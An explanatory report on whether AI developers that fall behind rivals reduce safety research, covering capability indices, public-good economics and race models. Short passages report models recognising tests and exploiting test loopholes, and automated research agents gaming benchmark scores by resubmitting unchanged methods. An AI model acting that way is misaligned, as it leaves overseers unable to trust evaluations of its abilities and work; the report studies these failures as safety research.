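# Do AI developers that fall behind cut safety research?

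## What falling behind means and what counts as safety research

AI safety research produces new knowledge about making AI systems reliable, controllable or hard to misuse. Universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies do some of it, and so do the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies compete to have the best model, and the researchers and computing power they give to safety could instead go to making their next model stronger. This raises the worry that companies that fall behind will move researchers and computing power from safety to catching up.

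In this report, "tapering" means a reduction in a developer's safety research, either in absolute terms or as a share of its research spending, after the developer falls behind. Tapering is hard to check for because people use "safety" for several different activities, and because evaluators can disagree in the same week about whether a company is ahead or behind.

### Research and precautions

Cars illustrate the difference between safety research and safety precautions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake caliper fault that could lengthen stopping distances. A recall is a precaution a manufacturer takes with its own product, and it need not involve any new science. An engineer who investigates why a brake material loses its grip when hot is doing safety research,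 and other carmakers can use her results once she publishes them.

An AI developer's precautions include testing, safeguards and delayed releases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models at release because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Fixing this requires research into how to catch a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because running the old tests more often would not solve the problem.

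A developer can cut safety research and keep its safety precautions, or the reverse. It could close its research group but still run tests that other people designed and hold back any model that fails them. It could also keep a productive research group but ship a model early with half the tests undone. But if models keep getting better at recognising tests, a developer with no research of its own will need other people's research to keep its precautions useful.

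Writing on competition often treats safety precautions and safety research as the same thing. Askell and colleagues use "responsible development" to cover testing, studying a system's social effects, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. They include technical research only "in some cases". Their argument that competition pushes companies to do less of all this is therefore mostly about precautions, and it does not follow that research shrinks as well. A developer in a hurry would probably drop precautions first, because delaying a release directly loses time, while a research group uses money and computing power but does not by itself hold up a launch.

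### Measuring a developer's position

A developer is trailing if its best model is clearly weaker than the best model available, and leading otherwise. Most such comparisons use a composite index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score.

One of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the non-profit research group Epoch AI. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Epoch takes results from more than fifty benchmarks, uses models tested on several of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and fits a single capability score for each model. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

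Gaps on this scale convert roughly into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer whose best model is seven points below the top is about six months behind. In a separate comparison on the same index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The size of the gap matters as well as the ranking. Askell and colleagues note that in a race with no finish line, a front-runner with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

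Epoch publishes an uncertainty range with each score, which helps in judging whether one model is clearly weaker than another. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores 142.7, with a 90% range from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores 144.6, with a range from 142.6 to 147.3. Google's central score is higher by less than two months of progress, and the ranges overlap, so it would be rash to treat OpenAI as a trailing developer that spring.

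The indices used to rank models also change. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the other index that developers and reporters often cite, the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September. By November, the same model scored about 57 on version 5 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Comparing scores from different versions could therefore make a model seem to have got worse when it had not.

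Release dates are a second measure of position. They show who first released a model of a given strength and how long the others took to match it. But outsiders see only what a company releases, so a developer that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing looks two months further behind than it is.

Falling behind can also mean trailing on sales. A firm with the best models may still sell less than its rivals, because buyers also care about price, speed and what their employer already pays for. In November 2026 OpenAI's best model ranked second on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI's models made up most of what Artificial Analysis calls the cost frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on both score and cost per task. A customer with a lot of routine work might sensibly choose OpenAI over the company with the top-ranked model.

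Revenue also pays for computing power, which is another measure of a developer's position and may predict the quality of its next model better than the current ranking does. In one estimate, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and it links the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to their growth in revenue and funding. The distinction between falling behind on models and falling behind on money could matter a good deal to whether a developer tapers its safety research. A developer with a weaker model can still afford its safety group if sales are healthy, while the developer with the best model may not be able to if it runs out of money.

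### Who leads at the end of 2026

As of 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra follows at about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Fable 5.2 also has the highest score recorded on Epoch's index, 174.

The ranking of developers depends on the task. OpenAI leads Artificial Analysis' tests of robotics and of scientific research workflows, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores no better than the model it replaced on Artificial Analysis' coding index. In November, Artificial Analysis named no Meta or xAI model among the leaders of its composite index. Two months earlier, though, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on coding, about three points behind the leader. On that evidence, Meta trails overall but comes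 close in one commercially important skill.

AI developers rarely hold first place for long. In February 2026 Google led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by four points (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead for most of the year, until Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and claimed the top spot again (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Within three weeks Google was third. Globaia counts twelve times since March 2023 that the record on Epoch's index passed from one company to another.

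If falling behind does lead developers to cut safety research, they presumably have to be behind for months, or at least management has to expect them to be, because no company resets its research budget every three weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google currently trade places at the front, so we can learn little about how any of them treats safety research from a week in third place. Better test cases are developers that stayed behind for a long time and former leaders that believed they had been overtaken for good.

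### What would show tapering

Three other claims often pass for tapering. Each can be true when tapering is not, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the developer did | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapering | Reduced its safety research after losing ground | Safety spending, staff or publications over several years, before and after the loss |
| Weaker precautions | Tested less, dropped a safeguard or released sooner | Test reports and release decisions for successive models |
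| Withdrawn promises | Deleted or softened a written commitment | The old and new versions of the document |
| No programme to begin with | Never did much safety research | Low figures from the start, with no fall |

Withdrawn promises get the most attention, probably because anyone can compare two versions of a document. Most of these promises are in frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols that leading companies adopt to keep the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its survey lists twelve developers with such a policy. Bengio and colleagues point out that most of these practices remain voluntary, so a company can generally rewrite its own policy. But a withdrawn pledge doesn't show that a company has cut safety research,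 and a company can shrink its research group while keeping every pledge.

A trailing developer that never did much safety research is easy to confuse with one that cut its research after falling behind. A poor grade on a safety scorecard doesn't distinguish between them, because it describes a developer at one moment and doesn't show whether its research has declined.

Showing that a developer tapered its safety research after falling behind requires data from some years before and after the date it lost its position, by a measure stated in advance. The most useful data would be the safety share, which is the fraction of a developer's research budget, staff or computing power that goes to safety research, together with the absolute amount. The two can move in opposite directions. If a developer spends $100 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety, and two years later $150 million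 of $3 billion, its safety spending has risen by half while its safety share has fallen from 10% to 5%. Anyone who alleges tapering should state whether the amount or the share fell.

Even a clear fall in the share of a developer's research devoted to safety would not show that falling behind caused it. Research budgets across the industry may be growing faster than safety teams can hire, in which case the share would drop at leading developers as well. Any fall therefore needs to be compared with the trend at developers that kept their place. Publication counts are the easiest data for an outsider to collect, but they have a further problem, because a company worried about helping its rivals may do the same research and publish less of it.

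Developers disclose far less than this. The closest figure to a safety share is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposes measures for the whole industry and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, written for Reuters, reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI systems themselves carried out, the share was 12%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates the sample to 13 to 20 July.

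Those numbers are probably somewhat low, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on human expertise than on machines. Companies have no standard method, so a rival that classified mixed projects differently could publish a higher share for the same work. The numbers also cover only one week, so they can't show a trend. They could serve as a baseline for testing whether Anthropic later tapers its safety research, if it keeps publishing figures on the same definitions. No comparable figures for safety spending or staff seem to be public for the developers that trail, which are the ones the claim is about.

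Outside checking has not filled the gap so far. Anthropic volunteered for an inspection by METR, which spent part of 2026 inside the company, with access to internal data, studying how far AI speeds up its research. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. More importantly for this question, Globaia reports in its summary of the assessment that before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities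 and safety.

### Less than before, or less than would be best

Underinvestment means spending less on safety research than would be best for society, regardless of what the developer spent before, so evidence of it is not evidence of tapering. A developer could double its safety budget three years in a row and still underinvest. A developer that has always ranked first on every index could underinvest too.

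Askell and colleagues explain why a company acting in its own interest may spend less on safety than would be best for society. Buyers would pay more for a safer product if they could tell how safe it was, but buyers of AI systems mostly can't, so the company may not earn back what it spends. Safety also benefits people who aren't customers, as when good brakes protect pedestrians, who pay the carmaker nothing. These arguments concern the safety of a company's own product, which brings the company at least some benefit through sales and reputation. Rivals can also use the findings of safety research, and how far a developer's spending on it is likely to fall short depends partly on how much they benefit.

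## Who gains from safety research and who gains from productivity

An AI developer that finds a cheaper way to train models can keep the method to itself and save money on every later model. A developer that finds a way to stop models deceiving their users gets a somewhat better product, but much of the benefit goes to rivals and the public. If developers that fall behind cut safety research, this difference is probably a large part of the reason.

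Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its producer can keep others from enjoying it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, combines these properties to get four kinds of good. An oil reserve is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Fish in the open ocean are rival but not excludable, because nobody can fence them off. An academic journal is excludable but not rival, because its publisher can shut out people without a subscription, but any number of subscribers can read it. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good. No country can shut another out of it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others.

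Most research falls short of being a pure public good, but it can still have spillovers, which are benefits that go to others who did not pay for them. A company that expects to benefit from its competitors' research has a reason to do less of its own, and if every company reasons this way, the total falls short of what would be best for society. Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety is open to this kind of free-riding. They point out that the computing power, money and skilled staff that go into safety research are rival and excludable, while the resulting knowledge often resembles a public good, so the developer bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit.

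Keeping a safety method secret does little to help a developer capture its benefit. If a developer hides how it stops its model from helping someone build a weapon, its rivals have to solve the problem themselves. But the people the weapon would have killed are better off whether or not the method is secret, and the developer can't charge them for it. So secrecy lets a developer keep nearly all of a productivity gain, but it mostly just stops a safety method from spreading.

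### What a developer can keep

A developer can keep almost all the benefits of an internal coding tool to itself. The tool helps its engineers write and test code faster, which lowers the cost of the next model, and the developer doesn't need to tell anyone outside how it works. Developers guard this kind of knowledge closely, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

Training from human feedback can serve both safety and productivity. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's version as progress in aligning models with what their users intend. The method also had commercial value. On prompts from OpenAI's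 customers, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mattered commercially. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher who had worked on the method defended that work partly by arguing that it had little commercial effect, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A reader replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The reply probably exaggerates, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free chat page. OpenAI gained from using RLHF early but could not keep the method to itself. Other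 developers adopted it, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that companies have refined it extensively and still rely on it in their most advanced systems.

A developer with no interest in safety would still want to train its models from human feedback. This makes gradual cuts to safety research harder to spot, because a developer that has fallen behind could keep its alignment team busy with improvements that customers notice and drop only the research that mostly benefits outsiders.

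Misuse filters, which block requests for help with cyberattacks and other harmful acts, mostly benefit potential victims. The developer gets some protection from scandal and lawsuits, but loses some sales when the filter blocks harmless requests. It can keep the details secret and has a legitimate reason to, since publishing them would help attackers get around the filter. The public gains less from one developer's filter if a rival's model of similar strength will answer the same request.

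Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, is harder for a developer to keep to itself. Blomquist and colleagues say that intellectual property protection can restrict a new technique for a while, but that the technique eventually influences practice across the field, where researchers have long posted papers and code for free. Rivals can then use it on their own models, and so can academics. But this depends on the custom of publishing, which a developer could decide to stop following.

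Published evaluations are the hardest of these outputs to stop others from using. A developer could keep a test of dangerous abilities private, but few outsiders would trust the results it reported, and nobody could use the test to compare its models with other developers' models. The test is more useful to regulators and customers when more developers use it, so its value depends on the developer sharing it freely. The developer that wrote it gets some credit and perhaps some influence over later rules.

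### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new safety method costs $10 million to develop. Once developers adopt it, it reduces the industry's expected losses from lawsuits and lost customers by $50 million and expected harm to the public by $200 million. Each developer bears a portion of the industry's losses equal to its share of sales. Suppose also that an internal coding tool costs $10 million and saves a developer 5% of its own research spending. The large developer spends $2 billion on research, and the small one spends $250 million.

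| | Developer with 40% of sales | Developer with 5% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Its gain from the safety method | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Rivals' gain from the safety method | $30 million | $47.5 million |
| Public's gain from the safety method | $200 million | $200 million |
| Does the method pay for itself? | Yes | No |
| Its gain from the coding tool | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| Rivals' gain from the coding tool | None | None |
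| Does the tool pay for itself? | Yes | Yes, narrowly |

The small developer gains an eighth as much as the large developer from each project, and if its research bill were under $200 million, it would not build the coding tool either. However, it keeps everything the tool saves but only 1% of the $250 million that the safety method is worth, and the rest goes to others.

On these numbers, only a developer with more than 20% of sales would pay for the method. A developer whose share fell from 40% to 5% would therefore have a purely financial reason to stop the research, which is the simplest economic argument for tapering. Because this argument depends on sales rather than model quality, a developer with the second-best model and a large customer base would still find the research worthwhile.

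The large developer also underinvests. It would turn down the same method at $30 million, although society would gain more than eight times that. If ten developers each had 10% of sales, none would pay even $10 million. According to Trout, safety research tends to be a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything, so when competition reduces each company's sales, it also reduces the return on that research.

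Sometimes one participant gains so much from a public good that it will pay for all of it alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it also fits the developer with 40% of sales. If that developer pays, the small developer gets its $2.5 million benefit for free, and society loses nothing from the small developer's refusal to contribute. The research can go unfunded when no developer is large enough to pay for it alone, or when two are and each waits for the other.

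### When someone else will build the decisive system

Many people in the industry expect one system, or one generation of systems, to be so capable that whoever builds it will shape much of what follows. A developer that shares this expectation has a second reason, besides the pressure to race, to lose interest in safety as it falls behind. If it is unlikely to build the decisive system, making its own models safe does little to change the outcome.

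Suppose a trailing developer has a 2% chance of building that system, and a new method would cut the chance that the system causes a catastrophe by one percentage point if its builder uses it. If only the trailing developer uses the method, the overall risk falls by 0.02 of a percentage point. If developers with a combined 90% chance of building the system use it, the risk falls by 0.9 of a point, or 45 times as much, regardless of who invented the method.

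A trailing developer's safety research can therefore be worth as much to society as a leader's, as long as other developers can use it. As it falls behind, a developer that cares about the outcome should move its safety researchers from problems specific to its own products to methods and tests that a leader could adopt. A developer that cares only about profit has no such reason to move them, because it would get almost none of the benefit.

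The leader must also be willing to adopt the method. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives may lead less careful developers to reject even convincing safety research. This is conjecture, but it fits the incentives. A leader has good reason to adopt a method that also makes its model more reliable, but might well ignore one that slows the model down or delays its release.

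### What the research costs

A trailing developer gains less from safety research and also finds some of it harder to do. Some failures appear only in the strongest models, or are so minor in weaker ones that nobody has built a test for them. A developer without one of the strongest models can study these failures only through whatever access its rivals sell.

Leading developers are also starting to automate safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes safety research done by AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time worked on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, and spent about half an hour training that model on a single chip. A separate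 program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

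The comparison favors the agents because the humans had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The price gap is still large enough to matter. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, and that is less than a day's pay for one of the human researchers.

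This does not clearly favour the leaders. The main experiment used small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the code is public. A trailing developer could rent the same agents and run the same search on its own models. For failures that already have good benchmarks, automation may make safety research affordable to developers that could never have hired a large team.

The leaders' advantage is clearer in a second experiment. Here the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and worked on an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, they raised its score to 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. A trailing developer can repeat this with its own unfinished models, but it can't test the method on a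 stronger model it doesn't have.

Cheap automated research is also not always sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that much alignment work consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe. Choosing tasks with clear scores partly avoids this problem, but Chen and colleagues still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts at such tasks. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Research without a clear score still needs skilled people, who are as expensive as before for a developer short of money.

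Automation also makes it harder to measure whether a developer is tapering its safety research. A developer that replaced half its safety researchers with AI agents might spend much less and learn just as much. Lower spending or fewer staff would then look like a cut in safety research even though the amount of research had not changed.

### Customers and accidents

Customers will generally pay for safety that prevents everyday failures, so developers keep more of the benefit of this research than the argument so far suggests. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, gives the example of hallucinations, where a model presents invented claims as fact. They put businesses off using AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would win customers from its competitors. A trailing developer might even find it easier to catch up by improving reliability than by trying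 to match the leader on every benchmark.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies therefore pay more for a safer model, and the developer profits from safety even though it isn't liable for the accidents. But it negotiates its fee with each agency and gets only part of what the safer model is worth to that agency, so it may still spend too little on safety.

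The shortfall can be large. In the version where agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, the developer's safety training is proportional to *s* raised to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*), where *s* is the developer's share of the gain and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well its training data suit the agencies' tasks. If *s* and *ρ* are both one half, the developer does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit.

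In Tsoy's model, the developer's safety investment never falls, and often rises, as the market grows or the number of business customers increases. This suggests that a developer losing customers would invest less in safety, but the model has only one developer, so it can't represent one that trails another. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and relies on assumptions about costs and bargaining rather than sales data.

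The customer argument is weakest for catastrophic risks. Customers can switch to a rival whose model succeeds at a task where another fails, but they can't see that one developer is slightly less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. Trout argues that competition should produce plenty of research on frequent, visible failures and too little on rare, severe ones. The evidence for the second claim is thin. It includes a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research deserved more priority. When the question listed biased AI among its examples, the same proportion wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that experts consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. The difference in wording is weak support for that inference, and the survey measured experts' opinions rather than spending.

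The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It also acknowledged that companies might have more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests, because a risky release could damage their reputations. Some of that damage spreads to other companies, since people frightened by one chatbot may distrust all chatbots. A developer that prevents an accident therefore protects its rivals' reputations too, and a small developer can free-ride on the care of large ones. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as an example of how refusing work on safety grounds can cost a developer revenue.

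Small developers can have a stronger motive than large ones to prevent accidents of moderate size, since a lawsuit that a large developer would survive could bankrupt a start-up. For very large accidents the effect reverses, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. A developer worth $500 billion would have to pay for all of it, but one worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If removing the risk cost $20 million, only the richer developer would have a financial reason to do it.

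Trout adds that the most pressing threat to many start-ups' survival is probably falling behind their competitors, and that a rare accident seems remote by comparison. Even if developers do fear a ruinous accident, that fear is mainly a reason to take precautions rather than to do research.

### Borrowing the leader's methods

A trailing developer could fairly argue that it doesn't need to repeat safety research that the leaders publish. Similarly, a small carmaker isn't considered reckless for buying good brakes instead of researching brake linings itself. If safety methods are close to a public good, society should want developers to use existing methods without paying for them.

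Chen and colleagues show how much even the leading developers rely on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods their agents proposed built on a previously published technique. Without a survey of existing research, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%, although each figure comes from a single run. In Tsoy's model, businesses do less safety training when the developer does more, but the combined total never falls. A trailing developer that closed its research group and spent the money on carefully applying published methods could end up with safer products.

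Applying borrowed safety techniques takes some expertise. A technique that works on one model may do little for another, so a developer needs people who can tell whether it works on their own model and notice if it stops working. This is a good reason for even a small developer to keep a few safety researchers.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to do the research before others can use it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci model companies deciding when to release AI products whose risks they don't fully know. Some hold back to learn from their rivals' experience, which can leave too few companies in the market. The paper is about releases, but research has the same problem, since little will get done if every developer plans to rely on others' research. One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance, with the insurer funding research that benefits all the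 developers it covers.

How much society loses when a trailing developer stops its safety research therefore depends on what it was studying. The loss may be slight if three leaders are already working on the same problem, but some problems have not had that much attention. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and added two that academics and non-profits had begun to explore but on which the three companies had published nothing. After also considering what each company stood to gain from each approach, they identified three likely gaps: multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other; safety by design, which includes attempts to build systems with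 mathematical proofs of how they will behave; and the study of models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The companies may have filled some of these gaps since 2024, but where they have not, a trailing developer that drops such work can't count on a leader to publish it instead.

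## What race models predict for the developer behind

A trailing developer with few customers earns little from safety research, even without time pressure. Race models add that pressure. In these mathematical models, developers compete to be first and choose between speed and safety. The predictions for a trailing developer depend heavily on the assumptions. Some models predict that it will be the most reckless competitor, while others predict that it will be too far behind for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Nearly all of these predictions concern precautions, so applying them to safety research requires further reasoning.

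### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a simple race model that later models build on. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a lower score. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

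A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the team minds losing. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The paper explains in words how the leader then chooses its safety level, and the algebra takes three steps:

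1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* minus the gap in capability. Overtaking by the smallest possible margin therefore pays it just under *s* − gap.
2. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The two options are equally good when *s* − gap = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = gap/*e*.

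The leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to the maximum possible level of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the trailing team would gain by undercutting it, and if it chose a lower one, it would take more risk than winning required.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The trailing team then gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or concedes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the trailing team could win with a level just below 0.5, and winning would be worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by conceding.

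*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises this model and also derives how much safety the trailing side chooses. When the highest score always wins, the trailing side's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's.

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Trailing team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
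| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The leader is less careful when a rival is close, but is unaffected by one far enough behind. The trailing team is always less careful than the leader unless enmity is zero. But at enmity 0.5, the trailing team becomes more careful as it falls further behind, because cutting safety enough to overtake the leader would take more risk than winning is worth.

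Even in this simple model, whether falling behind makes a developer less careful depends on whether it was previously ahead or level. At enmity 0.5, a developer that goes from leading by 0.3 to trailing by 0.3 cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.3, while one that goes from level with its rival to trailing by 0.3 raises its safety from 0 to 0.3.

### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a race in which each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + *e*, again capped at 1. When *e* (enmity) is 1, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team expects to lose unless its rival is weak too, so it gives up little by taking a risk that only matters if it wins.

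In a third version, teams don't know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster in this version, compared with 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know every team's capability.

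AI developers today are somewhere between the last two cases. They can compare released models on public indices, but they know much less about what their rivals have not released. A developer that is far behind has little reason to gamble if it can see the size of the gap, but if it knows only that its own model is weak, it may gamble in the hope that its rivals are also struggling.

A mistaken belief about the gap could have the same effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles and the US Air Force wrongly concluded that America was far behind. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. But a rapid build-up is not in itself evidence of weaker safety precautions. They also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases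 don't test it.

The revised model differs from the original race model mainly by adding luck. In the original, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. If luck also matters, cutting precautions gives a less certain advantage, and both sides are generally more careful. A trailing developer is therefore most tempted to skip tests when it believes that a slightly earlier release would reliably put it ahead.

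### When the trailing side gambles

In the models so far, each side makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two rival states over repeated rounds. In each round, a state can deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Its knowledge grows by chance, through three levels. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is much riskier than deploying a version below its level of knowledge. In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster per attempt is 11% in the first case and 1% in the second.

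A trailing state whose technology is weak, or whose hostility to its rival is only moderate, does not deploy its technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close behind deploys at once, because it can't bear to lose and its less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are level have a chance of winning honestly and a runner far behind gives up, but one slightly behind the leaders can win only by cheating.

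In this later model, the danger can fall when the trailing state catches up, because that state can then deploy technology just as powerful as before with a 1% risk instead of 11%. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, an exact tie is the most dangerous position. The results differ because knowledge in the later model makes a technology safer as well as more powerful, and because states can wait for more knowledge.

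Which of these models fits AI better depends on whether a developer that catches up also learns to control what it has built. It may not, since some failures appear only in the strongest AI systems. The basic version of the later model assumes that a state eventually learns to use the technology without risk, but the results are similar when Stafford and colleagues drop that assumption.

Stafford and colleagues' paper is about states and weapons. Companies probably have less enmity in this sense, because losing customers to a rival does a company far less harm than a catastrophe would. That would put most trailing developers in the group that holds back. One likely exception is a start-up that will go bankrupt unless it catches up. It has a great deal to lose, and Stafford and colleagues note that enmity in their model can also measure desperation. Another is a developer whose managers think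 a particular rival would misuse a decisive AI system. It may be willing to gamble even if its own finances are healthy.

### A race to the bottom

Askell and colleagues describe how precautions could decline across a whole industry, whichever company is ahead. One company spends less on safety so that it can move faster. Its competitors then expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut their own safety spending to recover. The companies may end up in much the same order as before, but all of them have riskier products, and each would have preferred that everyone had stayed careful.

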